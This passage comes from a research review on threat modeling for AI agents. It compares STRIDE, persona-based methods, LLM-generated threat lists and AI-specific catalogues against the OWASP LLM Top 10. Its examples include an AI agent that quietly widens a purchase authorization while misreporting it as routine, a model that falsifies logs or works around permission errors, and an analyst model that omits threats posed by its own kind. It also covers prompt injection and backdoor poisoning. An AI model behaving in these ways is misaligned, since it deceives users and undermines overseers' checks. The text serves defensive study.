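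The raters did not pick a severity directly. For each threat they filled in 11 standard measures of how easy the attack is and how much harm it does, plus ten factors for the ways an AI agent may amplify it, such as autonomy, tool use and memory. The researchers then calculated

score = 0.97 × (*B* + *A*) / 2,

where *B* is a base score from 0 to 10 that they derived from the 11 measures, and *A* is the sum of the ten factors, each of which is 0, 0.5 or 1. The multiplier of 0.97 reflects attacks that researchers have demonstrated but that nobody has observed in real deployments. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high.

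Pairs of raters put the same threat in the same band 92.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 84.6% to 98.0%). Raters matched the original scorer's band in 111 of 120 ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.802. Its interval runs from 0.520 to 0.978, so agreement may be only moderate.

The bands also hide some disagreement between raters. Moving one factor by half a point changes the score by about 0.24, so if one rater scores a threat at 5.5, another would have to differ by about six such steps, all in the same direction, to place it outside the medium band. Near the edge of a band, a single step can change the rating. One of the catalogue's threats, in which an attacker feeds misleading content to the shopping agent before it signs anything, scores 7.2 and counts as high. If a rater lowers one factor from 1 to 0.5,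 the score drops to 6.9 and the threat becomes medium.

Even perfect agreement on these scores would not show that the eight raters could have produced the catalogue. They received each threat in writing, with the system's architecture already fixed, and recognizing a threat that is already written down is easier than thinking of it. Another part of the same study illustrates this difference. Aviv and colleagues ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that has a language model carry out a STRIDE analysis, once on each of five versions of the payment system. Its output matched 32 of the 48 threats in the catalogue, 13 of them only in part, and missed the other 16. Two people with five years' security experience then examined those 16 and agreed that 15 were genuine threats, distinct from the ones the tool had found. They initially disagreed about whether the remaining one duplicated another entry.

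The annotators agreed almost completely on threats that another method had missed. The tool might have found some of them on a second run, and the annotators may have been inclined to accept threats already listed in a finished catalogue. But neither their agreement nor the severity scores could have shown that a STRIDE analysis would leave out a third of the list.

### Whether assumptions explain the differences

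Analysts who look at the same diagram may still picture different systems. If one assumes that the network encrypts all traffic and another doesn't, they will report different threats without either making a mistake. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined how common such assumptions are and what analysts do with them. The study collected 96 threat models of one system, 91 by master's students and 5 by experts, and the 640 assumptions the participants wrote down. The system was a commercial online service that generates documents such as invoices and payslips and delivers them by email, online banking or post. Everyone received the same diagram and had two and a half hours to look for every STRIDE threat type except denial of service and elevation of privilege.

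Van Landuyt and Joosen found that 58% of the students' assumptions and 74% of the experts' served to rule out threats. Participants also made different assumptions about the diagram. One took the email provider to be trustworthy. Another assumed that external services had no malicious intent but still declined to trust them. A third reasoned that the internal data flows all ran over a local network, and so ruled out tampering with them. About a quarter of the students made at least one assumption that the researchers judged implausible. One such assumption was that delivery reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, although the reports reveal who has received and read a document.

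These examples show how assumptions could make two analysts' lists of threats diverge, but not how much of the divergence comes from assumptions. Van Landuyt and Joosen found no discernible relationship between the number of assumptions in a threat model and the number of threats (p = 0.21). Counting assumptions is a weak test of their effect, because one broad assumption about the internal network can remove more threats than ten narrow ones. They did not measure how much the participants' lists of threats overlapped.

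The earlier Leuven study offers some evidence that differences in assumptions are not the main reason analysts find different threats. Most of its teams wrote down similar security assumptions, yet they differed enormously in how many of the applicable threats they found, so the written assumptions can't explain the difference. The teams may have held other assumptions that they never wrote down, or they may have overlooked threats. The Institute's finding about background and experience fits either explanation. A direct test would give one group of analysts a fixed list of assumptions, let those in a second group make their own, and compare how much the lists of threats overlap within each group.

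A shared assumption, by contrast, makes the analysts' lists more alike, because they all leave out the same threats. In the document study, the exercise directed participants to threats that originate outside the system, so their results can't show whether they would have agreed about threats from inside. The assumption that the model is trusted may have the same effect for AI agents. If every analyst makes that assumption, close agreement between them doesn't show that their lists are complete. If only some make it, their lists will lack a whole group of threats that the others include, such as the model falsifying its own logs or planting instructions in its memory for later.

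The payments study states a version of this assumption. Aviv and colleagues allow for four threat actors: the user, the merchant, the developer or operator, and an external attacker. They treat the shopping agent as an attack surface for these actors and attribute any malicious behavior to whoever operates or compromises it. Some of their threats come close to misalignment. In one, the shopping agent fills in missing purchase limits instead of asking the user, and so obtains a broader authorization than the user meant to give. A model could do this without any attacker, but the analyst must still name one of the four actors. The eight raters therefore agreed closely about a list of threats in which a misaligned agent could not appear as an actor. Aviv and colleagues chose to leave the agent out, even though they mention that Google's own specification treats every role played by a language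 model as a potential attacker.

Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend writing down both the assumption and the threats it excludes. In their data, 70% of the students' assumptions and 58% of the experts' stated only a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted", and not its effect on the analysis. For an AI agent, a fuller entry would read, "The model follows its operators' instructions, so at these elements of the diagram we exclude threats that begin with the model." If a test or an incident later casts doubt on the model, the team can return to just those elements. Van Landuyt and Joosen suggest that software could do this automatically by recalculating which threats arise when a trusted party misbehaves.

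Analysts can only record the assumptions they notice, though. About 12% of the assumptions in the study relied on trust in some outside party, but more than half of those didn't mention trust, so searching a threat model for the word would miss most of them. Most of the students (85%) also reported difficulty specifying their assumptions.

### Casting the model as the unwanted persona

Persona non Grata avoids this problem by starting from the attacker. A team that has to write a character sketch of the model can't treat it as trusted infrastructure. The Institute's hybrid method also allows for an attacker that isn't a person, since its template includes the question "Who or what instigates the attack?" One of the student-created characters in Mead's slides is a deceitful "drone follower", which may mean another drone in the swarm but could also mean a person.

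Mike already closely resembles an AI insider. His knowledge and equipment come from legitimate work, and he wants the damage to look like a malfunction. For the payments protocol, a team might describe a shopping agent that training has made too eager to complete purchases. Its goal is to complete the transaction. Its skills and access let it read the merchant's catalogue, draft the user's authorization and, when the user has left the session, sign the final purchase with its own key. In its misuse cases, the agent raises a $50 spending limit to $80, leaves out the restriction on who may receive the money, and describes both changes to the user as routine. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate almost this sequence with a malicious merchant behind it, but a team using the persona would find it without needing the merchant.

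If the method's consistency carried over to AI agents, an organization could have different teams assess different agents and still compare their results. It could also tell whether a new version of an agent had added threats or a new team had merely noticed different ones. Mead's example from the drone exercise gives some reason to expect this consistency. The students' characters include an angry engineer, a bored and greedy pilot, an activist and a famous hacker, but their attacks converge on the drone that leads the swarm. Their motives vary more than their targets, and an AI agent's permissions would similarly limit its targets.

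But the Institute measured consistency with mostly human personas, and people have much more experience of human grudges and greed than of what training does to a model's aims. Teams might agree on an AI persona because they have seen the same films, and their agreement would then be weak evidence about the system they are analyzing. The motivation field also fits a model badly, because an agent can do damage out of a habit, such as working around obstacles, without wanting anything like revenge or money. For such an agent, it is safer to start with its access and the harmful actions that access allows, and to treat the motive as optional.

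The hybrid method carries a related risk because the team prunes personas that seem unlikely. A team that trusts its AI model would prune the model first, so an organization that wants the model examined would have to exempt it from pruning.

Even with a well-chosen persona, the method would still be narrow. Persona non Grata teams found only a subset of the threat types, and the Institute's researchers suggest that the method may make certain classes hard to detect. A team that imagines an overeager shopping agent may never consider one that leaks the user's payment details, or two copies of a model that approve each other's mistakes. Adding a second team helps less than it would with STRIDE or Security Cards, because teams that reliably find the same threats also tend to miss the same ones. Writing several personas for one model would widen the search, but it would take more work and probably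 reduce consistency, since teams would have to choose which personas to write. A team could also use the persona to establish that the model may be hostile, then go through the diagram and ask what such a model could do at each data flow, store and tool within its reach.

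## Whether diagrams and language models help the analyst

Security teams draw data flow diagrams to help them find threats. Researchers have only recently begun to test how much the diagrams help, and the results vary by task. Some analysts now also consult a language model or have one write the whole list of threats. This can be a problem when the system under analysis also contains a language model, because the model under suspicion and the one analyzing it may have the same blind spots.

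### Looking up facts in a diagram

Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) ran the first of these tests in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*. They asked 24 master's students in Hamburg six questions about each of two open-source applications, both made up of many small services that call one another. Each student worked on the applications in separate sessions a week apart, with the source code and a short description for both but a data flow diagram for only one. Notes on the diagram marked security features such as encryption, and each item had a link to the code that showed it was there.

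With the diagram, the average score rose from 4.79 to 6.75 out of 9, a gain of 41% (p = 0.0025). The students were no faster, taking 35 minutes with the diagram and 34 without. The gain varied a lot between questions:

| Question | Maximum score | Without diagram | With diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which port does the gateway use? | 1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Which library implements the gateway? | 1 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
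| Which services does a given service connect to? | 2 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Are those connections encrypted? | 2 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Do all the business services check authorization? | 2 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| Which service handles authorization? | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Of the individual questions, only the one about connections showed a statistically significant gain. To answer it from the code, students had to recognize several ways one service can contact another. With the diagram, they found the right circle and followed its arrows. This result is the most relevant to AI agents because an analyst who suspects one component needs to know what it can reach.

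The students were mostly looking up facts that the diagram contained, though, and the researchers had supplied an accurate diagram, whereas a team that draws its own may leave out an arrow. The diagram also didn't help students cite the code that supported their answers. They scored 2.71 out of 9 for evidence with it and 3.08 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Students who used the links to the code for most questions scored about four times as high on evidence as those who didn't, but they had chosen to use the links, so diligence may explain part of the difference.

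The encryption question was unusual because the correct answer was "no" for every connection. The diagram seemed to help, but students had to infer the answer from a missing label. Schneider and colleagues point out that such diagrams cannot explicitly show that a safeguard is absent, which they consider the hardest of the open problems they identified. A missing encryption label may mean that someone checked and found no encryption, or that nobody checked. The same doubt arises when an arrow runs from an AI model to a payment tool with no note about human approval. A team can write "no approval step, checked" beside the arrow, but it can't do this for every conceivable safeguard, so it has to decide beforehand which ones matter.

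### Judging whether a threat is real

Adding a data flow diagram had no significant effect on how well students separated real threats from invented ones in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The study gave 98 students in two countries a list that mixed the two. Some students had the data flow diagram in addition to a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. In the slides *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Mbaka (2025) adds that performance with and without the extra diagram was statistically equivalent, which is a stronger result than finding no significant difference.

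Mbaka and Tuma (2024) planned a related experiment that added advice from a language model. They published the plan in advance as *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*, together with a pilot on 41 students. Participants would judge threats to two common tasks: updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Half the threats would be bogus. One group would get a diagram, another help from ChatGPT-3.5, a third both and a fourth neither. Mbaka and Tuma predicted that participants with either aid would do better than those with none, and that those with both would do best.

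Neither prediction held. According to Mbaka's slides on the experiment, titled "Less is more", having some material was no better than having none, and adding more did not help either. The slides give no scores, so a small benefit remains possible. They also describe diagrams and language models as equivalent. But the plan included equivalence tests only for how useful participants *thought* the aids were, so this result is probably about opinions, not accuracy.

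One of the bogus threats in the plan suggests why a diagram may not help. In it, an attacker with no account or privileges submits code to the repository. The plan lists this threat as bogus because GitHub lets owners set rules that block such changes. To reject it, a participant has to know about those rules and assume that the owner has turned them on, and a data flow diagram doesn't provide either piece of information. The language model result is less informative today because ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old.

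These experiments do not show whether a diagram helps people think of threats themselves, because the Hamburg students answered prepared questions and Mbaka's participants judged a prepared list of threats.

### Language models as authors of threat lists

Evaluations of language models as threat analysts reach very different conclusions, partly because they score the models against different things. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), the plan for the tool that Adamov and colleagues later tested, notes that researchers have no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model.

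The least favorable results come from a comparison with people. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compares 56 threat models, which six tools produced for two systems that use biometric login, with four baselines representing the work of human novices and experts. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, especially on expert-level threats. The choice of prompt mattered about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability.

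The researchers used software to match threats by similarity of meaning, which makes the study easy to repeat but could miss matches between differently worded descriptions. Because people wrote the reference list, a tool also gets no credit for a valid threat they left out.

The strongest evidence for language models comes from a test by Adamov and colleagues, whose own tool, built on GPT-5, covered far more of the known flaws than Microsoft's did. They renamed the two practice applications before the test because both might have appeared in the model's training data. This was sensible, but a model could still recognize an application from its structure. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for threat modeling of cloud systems, warns that many security tests risk mistaking memorization for understanding.

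The scoring also favored the tool, because listing more threats could raise the score but never lower it. A language model first removed threats from the list that it classified as hallucinated. Adamov and colleagues then counted the remaining threats as valid if they fitted a recognized framework, whether or not they matched a known flaw.

The two studies may both be right. Developers build practice applications around well-known kinds of flaw, which language models' training data covers extensively. The threats that experts find and novices miss probably depend more on how a particular system works. The studies also used different models, and newer ones have since surpassed them all, so a current model could find more threats than the low scores suggest.

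More recent evidence comes from penetration testing, in which testers attack a running system to find its flaws. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 40 people in 20 matched pairs, where one member of each pair could use a language model. On average, people with the model scored 65.95 and found 9.4 high-severity or critical flaws, while those without it scored 26.75 and found 4.1. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model had both a higher score and more findings. However, the highest individual score came from someone without the model.

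Together, the 20 people who had the model reported 104 distinct findings, while the other 20 reported 62, so the model did not narrow the range of what people found. This is good evidence that models can help people find security flaws. But a penetration tester can try a model's suggestion on the system to see whether it works, which an analyst with only a diagram cannot do.

### Whether the lists are usable

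A list of threats can score well and still be of little use to developers. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues argue this in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, using examples from a face recognition system. One tool listed logging all successful and failed logins as a threat, although it is a safeguard. ChatGPT generated a threat in which attackers try one set of facial measurements after another, and recommended limiting repeated attempts. The researchers class this as mindless repetition of common security knowledge. They want a description to identify the design flaw, propose a fix, explain why the threat matters, and fit the system at hand.

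Experts have rated some tools more favorably. In a survey in *Auspex* (2025), they found the threats one tool listed clear and mostly agreed that the tool improved threat modeling when combined with human expertise. The tool's developers ran the survey, and it measured opinions of the listed threats, so it can't show what the tool missed.

Shostack doubts that chatbots will produce decent threat models soon. In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he worries about accuracy, and that people will be persuaded by the confident tone of the output and find it too tedious to examine closely. Judging a threat model also takes some of the skill needed to write one. He concedes that a chatbot might still improve security where the alternative is no threat modeling, or threat modeling by untrained people.

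Shostack returned to the subject in 2026 with *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, on the same blog. A technology site had published a model's review of a code sample, and the review listed five security problems, including passwords written into the code. Shostack objects to the threat model that came with the list, though he doesn't dispute the problems themselves. He calls the threat model "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". It starts from assets and attackers, and its list of assets mixes targets, methods of attack and consequences.

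The muddled list is a fault because developers would struggle to act on it. Starting from assets is less obviously a mistake, since the risk-first teams in the company trials did so and found more of the serious threats than the STRIDE teams. Shostack is also judging a single answer to a general prompt, while specialized tools give the model more structure. He sells training in threat modeling and sits on the advisory board of a company that makes such tools, which gives him reasons to favor both skilled people and good software.

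### Repeated runs and the cost of checking

Language models can give different answers to the same question. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight small models, in 52 configurations, on sorting six threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE types. In some configurations the model always chose the most likely next word, while in others it chose partly at random and the researchers ran each question ten times. How the model chose words significantly affected its answers and how often they were valid. Larger models generally did better, but the researchers judged none of the gains sufficient for reliable threat modeling.

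Results from small models are weak evidence of what the best models can do, and sorting six threats is a much narrower task than finding them. Pourhanifeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger commercial models sometimes misread the viewpoint of a threat. This matters here because a language model doing the analysis could mistake a threat *from* an AI model for a threat *against* it.

Combining runs helps, but less than it would if each run missed flaws independently. Adamov and colleagues ran their tool three times in each configuration and pooled the results. On the imitation bank, it missed 9 of the 63 flaws with one round of extra documentation and 11 with two rounds. If these omissions were independent, about 1.6 flaws (9 × 11 / 63) would appear in both sets, but 5 did. The second configuration caught only 4 of the 9 flaws that the first had missed, while an unrelated analyst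 with the same recall would have caught about 7. Some flaws may be hard to see, in which case two people would also share omissions. Still, a team can't treat another run of the same model as an independent review.

It is also unclear how much time the tools save. Adamov and colleagues did not measure time or analyst effort. People in the earlier experiments each found at most about two correct threats an hour. A tool might write 50 threats in a few minutes, but someone would then have to check them, which would take more than four hours at five minutes each.

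### When the analyst is the same kind of model as the suspect

Automated methods such as ASTRIDE, which extends STRIDE to AI agents, use language models to do the analysis. This raises a practical concern when a company asks a model to list the threats from an agent that runs on the same model. If the model misses a threat, the omission might be related to the agent's aims, whereas a human analyst's omissions have nothing to do with them.

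A model could omit a relevant behavior from its list without any deceit. For example, a coding agent may have learned in training to work around permission errors to finish a job. Another copy of the model, asked to analyze that agent, might treat this as ordinary problem-solving and leave it off the list, even though the operators need to know about it.

The model could also omit threats deliberately, but it would have to recognize that its operators will use the list to restrict a model like itself, have some aim that the restrictions would frustrate, and leave out the relevant threats while keeping the rest of the list convincing. Hijacking is a simpler version of the problem. If the model reads the same project documents as the agent, an instruction that an attacker has hidden there could steer both.

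None of the studies described here tests whether a model overlooks threats posed by models like itself, so this difficulty is an inference. The GPT-5 tool's success with the flaws in the bank's AI customer support is some evidence against the broadest form of this inference, although all of those flaws were openings for an outside attacker.

Evidence from related tasks suggests that a second copy of the model might approve an incomplete list too readily. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that map out possible attacks, cites research showing that language models are lenient judges, prefer their own output and agree only moderately with human raters. The preference for their own output concerns the quality of text, and it doesn't show that a model would protect another copy of itself.

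Switching to a different model should help, particularly against aims that one company's training produced. But different models may make similar mistakes. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security Surveys* (2026) found that models' answers to security surveys were often similar and only weakly matched those of human experts. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), all five models rated security risks lower, on average, than senior experts did. The senior experts also gave higher ratings than the human participants as a whole, so some of that gap may reflect their caution.

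*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a language model to simulate several experts estimating ransomware risk, and the simulated experts' estimates varied less than those of real experts. According to the paper, the smaller variation could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of diversity. All three studies examined ratings and opinions rather than omitted threats, but they suggest that a second model is a less independent check than a second person.

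*Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) found that simulated team sessions between AI agents can make lists of privacy threats more accurate and complete. That is a good reason to use them for ordinary threats, but if all the agents run on the suspect model, they may all miss the same threats. The study also found that models running on an organization's own machines can match those in the cloud, which gives the organization more models to choose from as the analyst.

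Human review is the usual safeguard, but it catches wrong entries better than missing ones. In the payments study, the people who confirmed the threats that STRIDE-GPT had missed worked from a separate catalogue. A reviewer who sees only the model's list has no catalogue to compare it with, and Shostack fears that the list may bore the reviewer and its confident tone may impress them. It is safer for a person to list what the suspect model could do before reading a model's list.

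Researchers could test the inference by training a harmful habit into one copy of a model, building an agent on that copy, and having both the altered copy and an unaltered one analyze the agent from the same diagram. If the altered copy left the habit out of its analysis more often, that would show that its omissions depend on its training. Repeating the test with a model from another company would show how much independence comes from changing suppliers.

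Until someone does this, a team can limit how much the analyst leaves out by making a table with a row for every arrow leaving the suspect model and a column for each threat type. Every cell must contain a threat or a reason for not listing one. A script can find empty cells without a language model, but it can't detect whether the analyst listed a trivial threat and left out a serious one, so a person still has to read the rows for the most powerful tools.

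## Three AI-specific methods tried on one company's email system

Analysts who doubt that a general checklist suits AI can use a threat catalogue written for AI. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three AI-specific methods to a local company's email system. All three led the researchers to threats in which an attacker corrupts or overloads the model, but none led them to excessive agency, the threat on their reference list closest to a hostile model.

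### The system and its 166 prompts

The system turns customers' emails into market reports. Language models read the emails and their PDF attachments, prepare customer records and write the reports. The models run on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and Microsoft's Power Platform coordinates the workflow. The paper says that language models assist three of the ten processes, but it analyzes four: PDF processing, email processing, record preparation and report generation.

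Microsoft's table of threat types for each element gives the following count for the whole diagram:

| Element | Number in the diagram | Threat types for each | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Data store | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Data flow | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| External entity | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 46 | | 166 |

Each pair only prompts the analyst to look for threats. With one pair, for example, the analyst considers whether anyone could tamper with the flow that carries finished reports, and may find no way to do it or several.

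The researchers analyzed only 15 of the 46 elements: the four AI-assisted processes and the 11 flows they list as entering or leaving them. These account for at most 57 of the 166 pairs. The researchers didn't run plain STRIDE for comparison, so the study can't show whether the AI-specific methods found more than plain STRIDE would have.

### How the researchers chose the methods

In June 2025 the researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 337 papers. They narrowed these to 137 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 8 by reading the full texts. From those they wanted methods that were aimed at generative AI and had been validated in a case study. Only two met both conditions, so they relaxed the case study requirement to include a third.

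The paper is inconsistent about which method this was. Its text names ADMIn, but its table lists a case study for ADMIn and only a proof of concept for the AI-as-a-Service framework. The table is probably right, since ADMIn's own paper reports two case studies. The choice made little difference because the eight papers included only these three methods for generative AI.

The first method comes from *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), in which Ericsson researchers analyzed one planned architecture for offering AI services over future 6G mobile networks. As Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe the method, analysts draw a data flow diagram, sort its parts into data, models, environment and processes, and consult a list of STRIDE threats and possible mitigations for each group. The lists include long-studied attacks on machine learning, such as model extraction, in which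 an attacker copies a model by querying it.

The second method comes from Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), in *ADMIn*, whose title stands for attacks on dataset, model and input. Analysts begin with a standard diagram of how developers build AI software, from collecting data to deployment. They delete the steps their own software skipped and add any that are missing. Then they go through each step and attach the attacks that apply:

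- Attacks on data steal the training data or poison it.
- Attacks on the model alter it, copy it or work out the rules it enforces.
- Attacks on inputs include prompt injection, flooding the model with requests, disguising something so that the model misclassifies it, and intercepting data on its way in or out.

An optional last step relates each attack to STRIDE. ADMIn's two case studies were an app that identifies New Zealand plants and animals from photos, and software that spots potholes. Neither takes text prompts, so the case studies didn't test the part of the method that covers prompt injection.

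*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes the third method, ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three with its own software. The user first names the most important asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data, and then draws the system using a library of 72 symbols for AI-related parts. The software reads the labels on these symbols and looks up matching threats in catalogues from the EU's cybersecurity agency, the security nonprofit OWASP and the research organization MITRE. The user decides which threats apply and looks up controls for them. In an optional last step, the user guesses how often an incident might happen and what it might cost, and the software runs 100,000 simulations to turn these guesses into a range of financial losses.

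Von der Assen and colleagues had tested the tool on a healthcare platform in which four experts had found 44 threats. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then used the tool on the same platform. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist with little understanding of AI, found every relevant threat. However, the tool's catalogue of 96 threats already contained all 44, so anyone who accepted every suggestion would also have found them all.

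### Coverage of the OWASP list

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the methods using the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks for software built on large language models. They recorded where in the company's diagram each method had revealed a threat that matched one of the list's ten categories.

| OWASP category (2025) | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
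|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
| 3. Supply chain | None | None | None |
| 4. Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
| 5. Improper output handling | None | None | None |
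| 6. Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| 7. System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 9. Misinformation | None | None | None |
| 10. Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same four of the nine applicable categories, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of those four. Using all three methods together therefore covers no more categories than using ADMIn alone. ThreatFinderAI marked the most places, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' claim that it gave the broadest support is true only in that sense.

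The methods differ on only one category, prompt injection. The researchers considered it relevant to all four AI-assisted processes when using ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, but the AI-as-a-Service framework has no entry under that name.

All three methods showed ways the system could disclose sensitive information. The AI-as-a-Service framework includes attacks that infer a model's training data from its answers. With ADMIn, the researchers marked three flows that carry content out of the models, but not those that only report a processing status.

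All three methods also covered poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data or the model. The AI-as-a-Service framework doesn't explicitly list data poisoning, so the researchers treated it as a form of tampering. Under every method, they marked PDF processing and report generation as at risk of unbounded consumption, because an attacker could send oversized or malicious inputs to exhaust their computing resources.

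Five applicable categories have no entry under any method. One is supply chain, which covers weaknesses in models, data and software from other companies. This is a notable gap for a company that relies entirely on outside models. The other four are improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without adequate checks; system prompt leakage, which reveals the operator's standing instructions for the model; misinformation, which is false output that looks credible; and excessive agency.

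Some of these results depend on how the researchers matched threats to categories. They say they left a category blank whenever the match was unclear, which is sensible, but a more generous reader could have given each of these two methods one more category: the AI-as-a-Service framework and ADMIn. The framework includes evasion attacks, which the paper describes as manipulating inputs to alter the model's behavior or bypass its intended logic, and these are close to prompt injection. ADMIn includes an attack for working out the rules a model enforces, which resembles system prompt leakage. Even a generous reader would not find excessive agency in ADMIn, because none of its attacks concerns how much the model is allowed to do.

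### What the developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team rated the methods on a six-point scale across seven dimensions, including whether a method identified important threats and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average on all seven. Every method received its lowest ratings for identifying threats involving people's interaction with the technology.

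The team rated the methods from a report, without having used any of them. The report described each method, its results for their system and its coverage of the OWASP list. Their effort ratings are therefore predictions. Their effectiveness ratings are not independent of the coverage table, because they had just seen that ThreatFinderAI had the most entries. For these reasons, the researchers treat the survey as a record of first impressions.

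The written answers are more informative. The developers named prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure as the most valuable findings. One said of data leaking through cloud services that "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". So a team can learn something from a catalogue of known attacks even when it omits half the reference list. The developers also asked for templates, a short training session and a link to their task-tracking system.

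ADMIn, which starts from attacks, scored below the other two methods for finding relevant threats and suggesting clear fixes. Kumar and colleagues had argued that starting from attacks may suit organizations that buy AI software better than starting from assets, which they consider more useful to developers and vendors. This company buys its models, so the ratings run counter to that argument. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn's attacks on the model had little relevance for a team that doesn't build models. However, the ratings came from only seven people reading a written summary, so they aren't conclusive.

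### Why excessive agency is the closest to a hostile model

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a model, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". It attributes the vulnerability to a model having more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The common triggers it lists are models that make things up or perform poorly, and prompt injection by a malicious user, a compromised tool or another agent. The definition is broad enough to include a model with bad aims of its own, although the list does not mention one.

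The company's report generator shows how this differs from an attack on the model. It uses customer records and authorization data to produce a report for one customer. Suppose its account can read every customer's records. A hidden instruction in an email might make the model put one customer's figures into another's report. The model might also do this by mistake, or because training made it tend to use all the data it can reach. An analyst using ADMIn would find the first case and might recommend screening the emails, which would not prevent the other two. Limiting the account to one customer's records for each report would prevent the leak in all three cases.

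Similarly, if the model itself reads the authorization data and decides what a customer may see, a hostile model could ignore the data. OWASP recommends that the systems receiving the model's requests check authorization themselves. It also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, though a hostile model might mislead the approver about what an action does.

ADMIn misses this category because every entry in its taxonomy describes something an adversary does to the data, the model or the inputs, while excessive permissions are a design fault that exists before any attack. Kumar and colleagues mention that an attacker who alters a model can make it carry out malicious actions. But they record only the alteration as a threat, and they consider it less likely because it usually requires full access to the model's algorithms. The analyst has no step for asking what the altered model could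 then do. STRIDE's treatment of elevation of privilege has much the same gap.

ThreatFinderAI starts from assets instead, but it can narrow the analysis too early. In a second test, von der Assen and colleagues helped a legal advice company consider using a language model to draft objection letters. The company chose the confidentiality of customer data as its main goal. It treated accuracy as less critical because a legal advisor would check each letter. The tool had identified ten assets but displayed only the four related to confidentiality. The analysis ended with three key threats, all about data leaking. Nobody pursued the possibility that the model might write subtly bad letters and a busy advisor might approve them.

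Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues see the missing category mainly as a problem of people relying too much on AI output. They propose that future methods show where flawed output could travel and who is responsible for checking it. This would help in the law firm's case, but not with a model that can act before anyone reads its output, where the model's permissions matter more.

### One system and an imperfect reference list

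The study covers only one system, whose models may have little freedom. They seem mostly to turn emails and records into other text inside a fixed workflow. If they cannot choose their own actions, an analyst could reasonably rate excessive agency a minor risk here, and its absence from the results would matter less. An agent that can issue refunds or run commands would be a harder test of the methods.

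All three methods also date from 2024, and the literature search ended in mid-2025. The results show gaps in those methods but are weak evidence about newer methods designed for agents.

OWASP (2026) has also updated the reference list since the study, publishing a new edition on August 3, 2026 that draws on thousands of real incidents. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, this edition kept all ten categories, so the methods' coverage would be the same, but the new order makes the gaps look worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and misinformation from ninth to seventh.

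OWASP still ranks prompt injection first, although it would not make the top ten on the number of incidents alone. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks become public. That is plausible, but judging by the incident counts, the three methods still seem to miss some common failures. None of them covered misinformation, which is among the top risks by number of incidents.

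A method could cover the whole list and still be unable to handle a deliberately hostile model, because the list has no category for misaligned models. The closest entry, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), warns that a hidden backdoor could turn a model into a "sleeper agent", but an outsider plants that backdoor, so this is hijacking rather than misalignment. A method that did include misaligned models would get no credit for it in this comparison. OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, does include "rogue agents", but the researchers did not score the methods against it.

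## Adding threat categories and layers for AI agents

Researchers and security companies have proposed ways to extend STRIDE for agents since the three methods tried on the email system appeared. ASTRIDE adds a threat type, STRIDE-AI redefines the existing six, and MAESTRO divides the system into layers and lists threats for each. All three give the analyst more AI threats to look for, but they help against a hostile model only if the new entries cover cases where the model itself is the threat actor. Most of the entries describe an outsider who manipulates the model.

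### ASTRIDE: a seventh threat type

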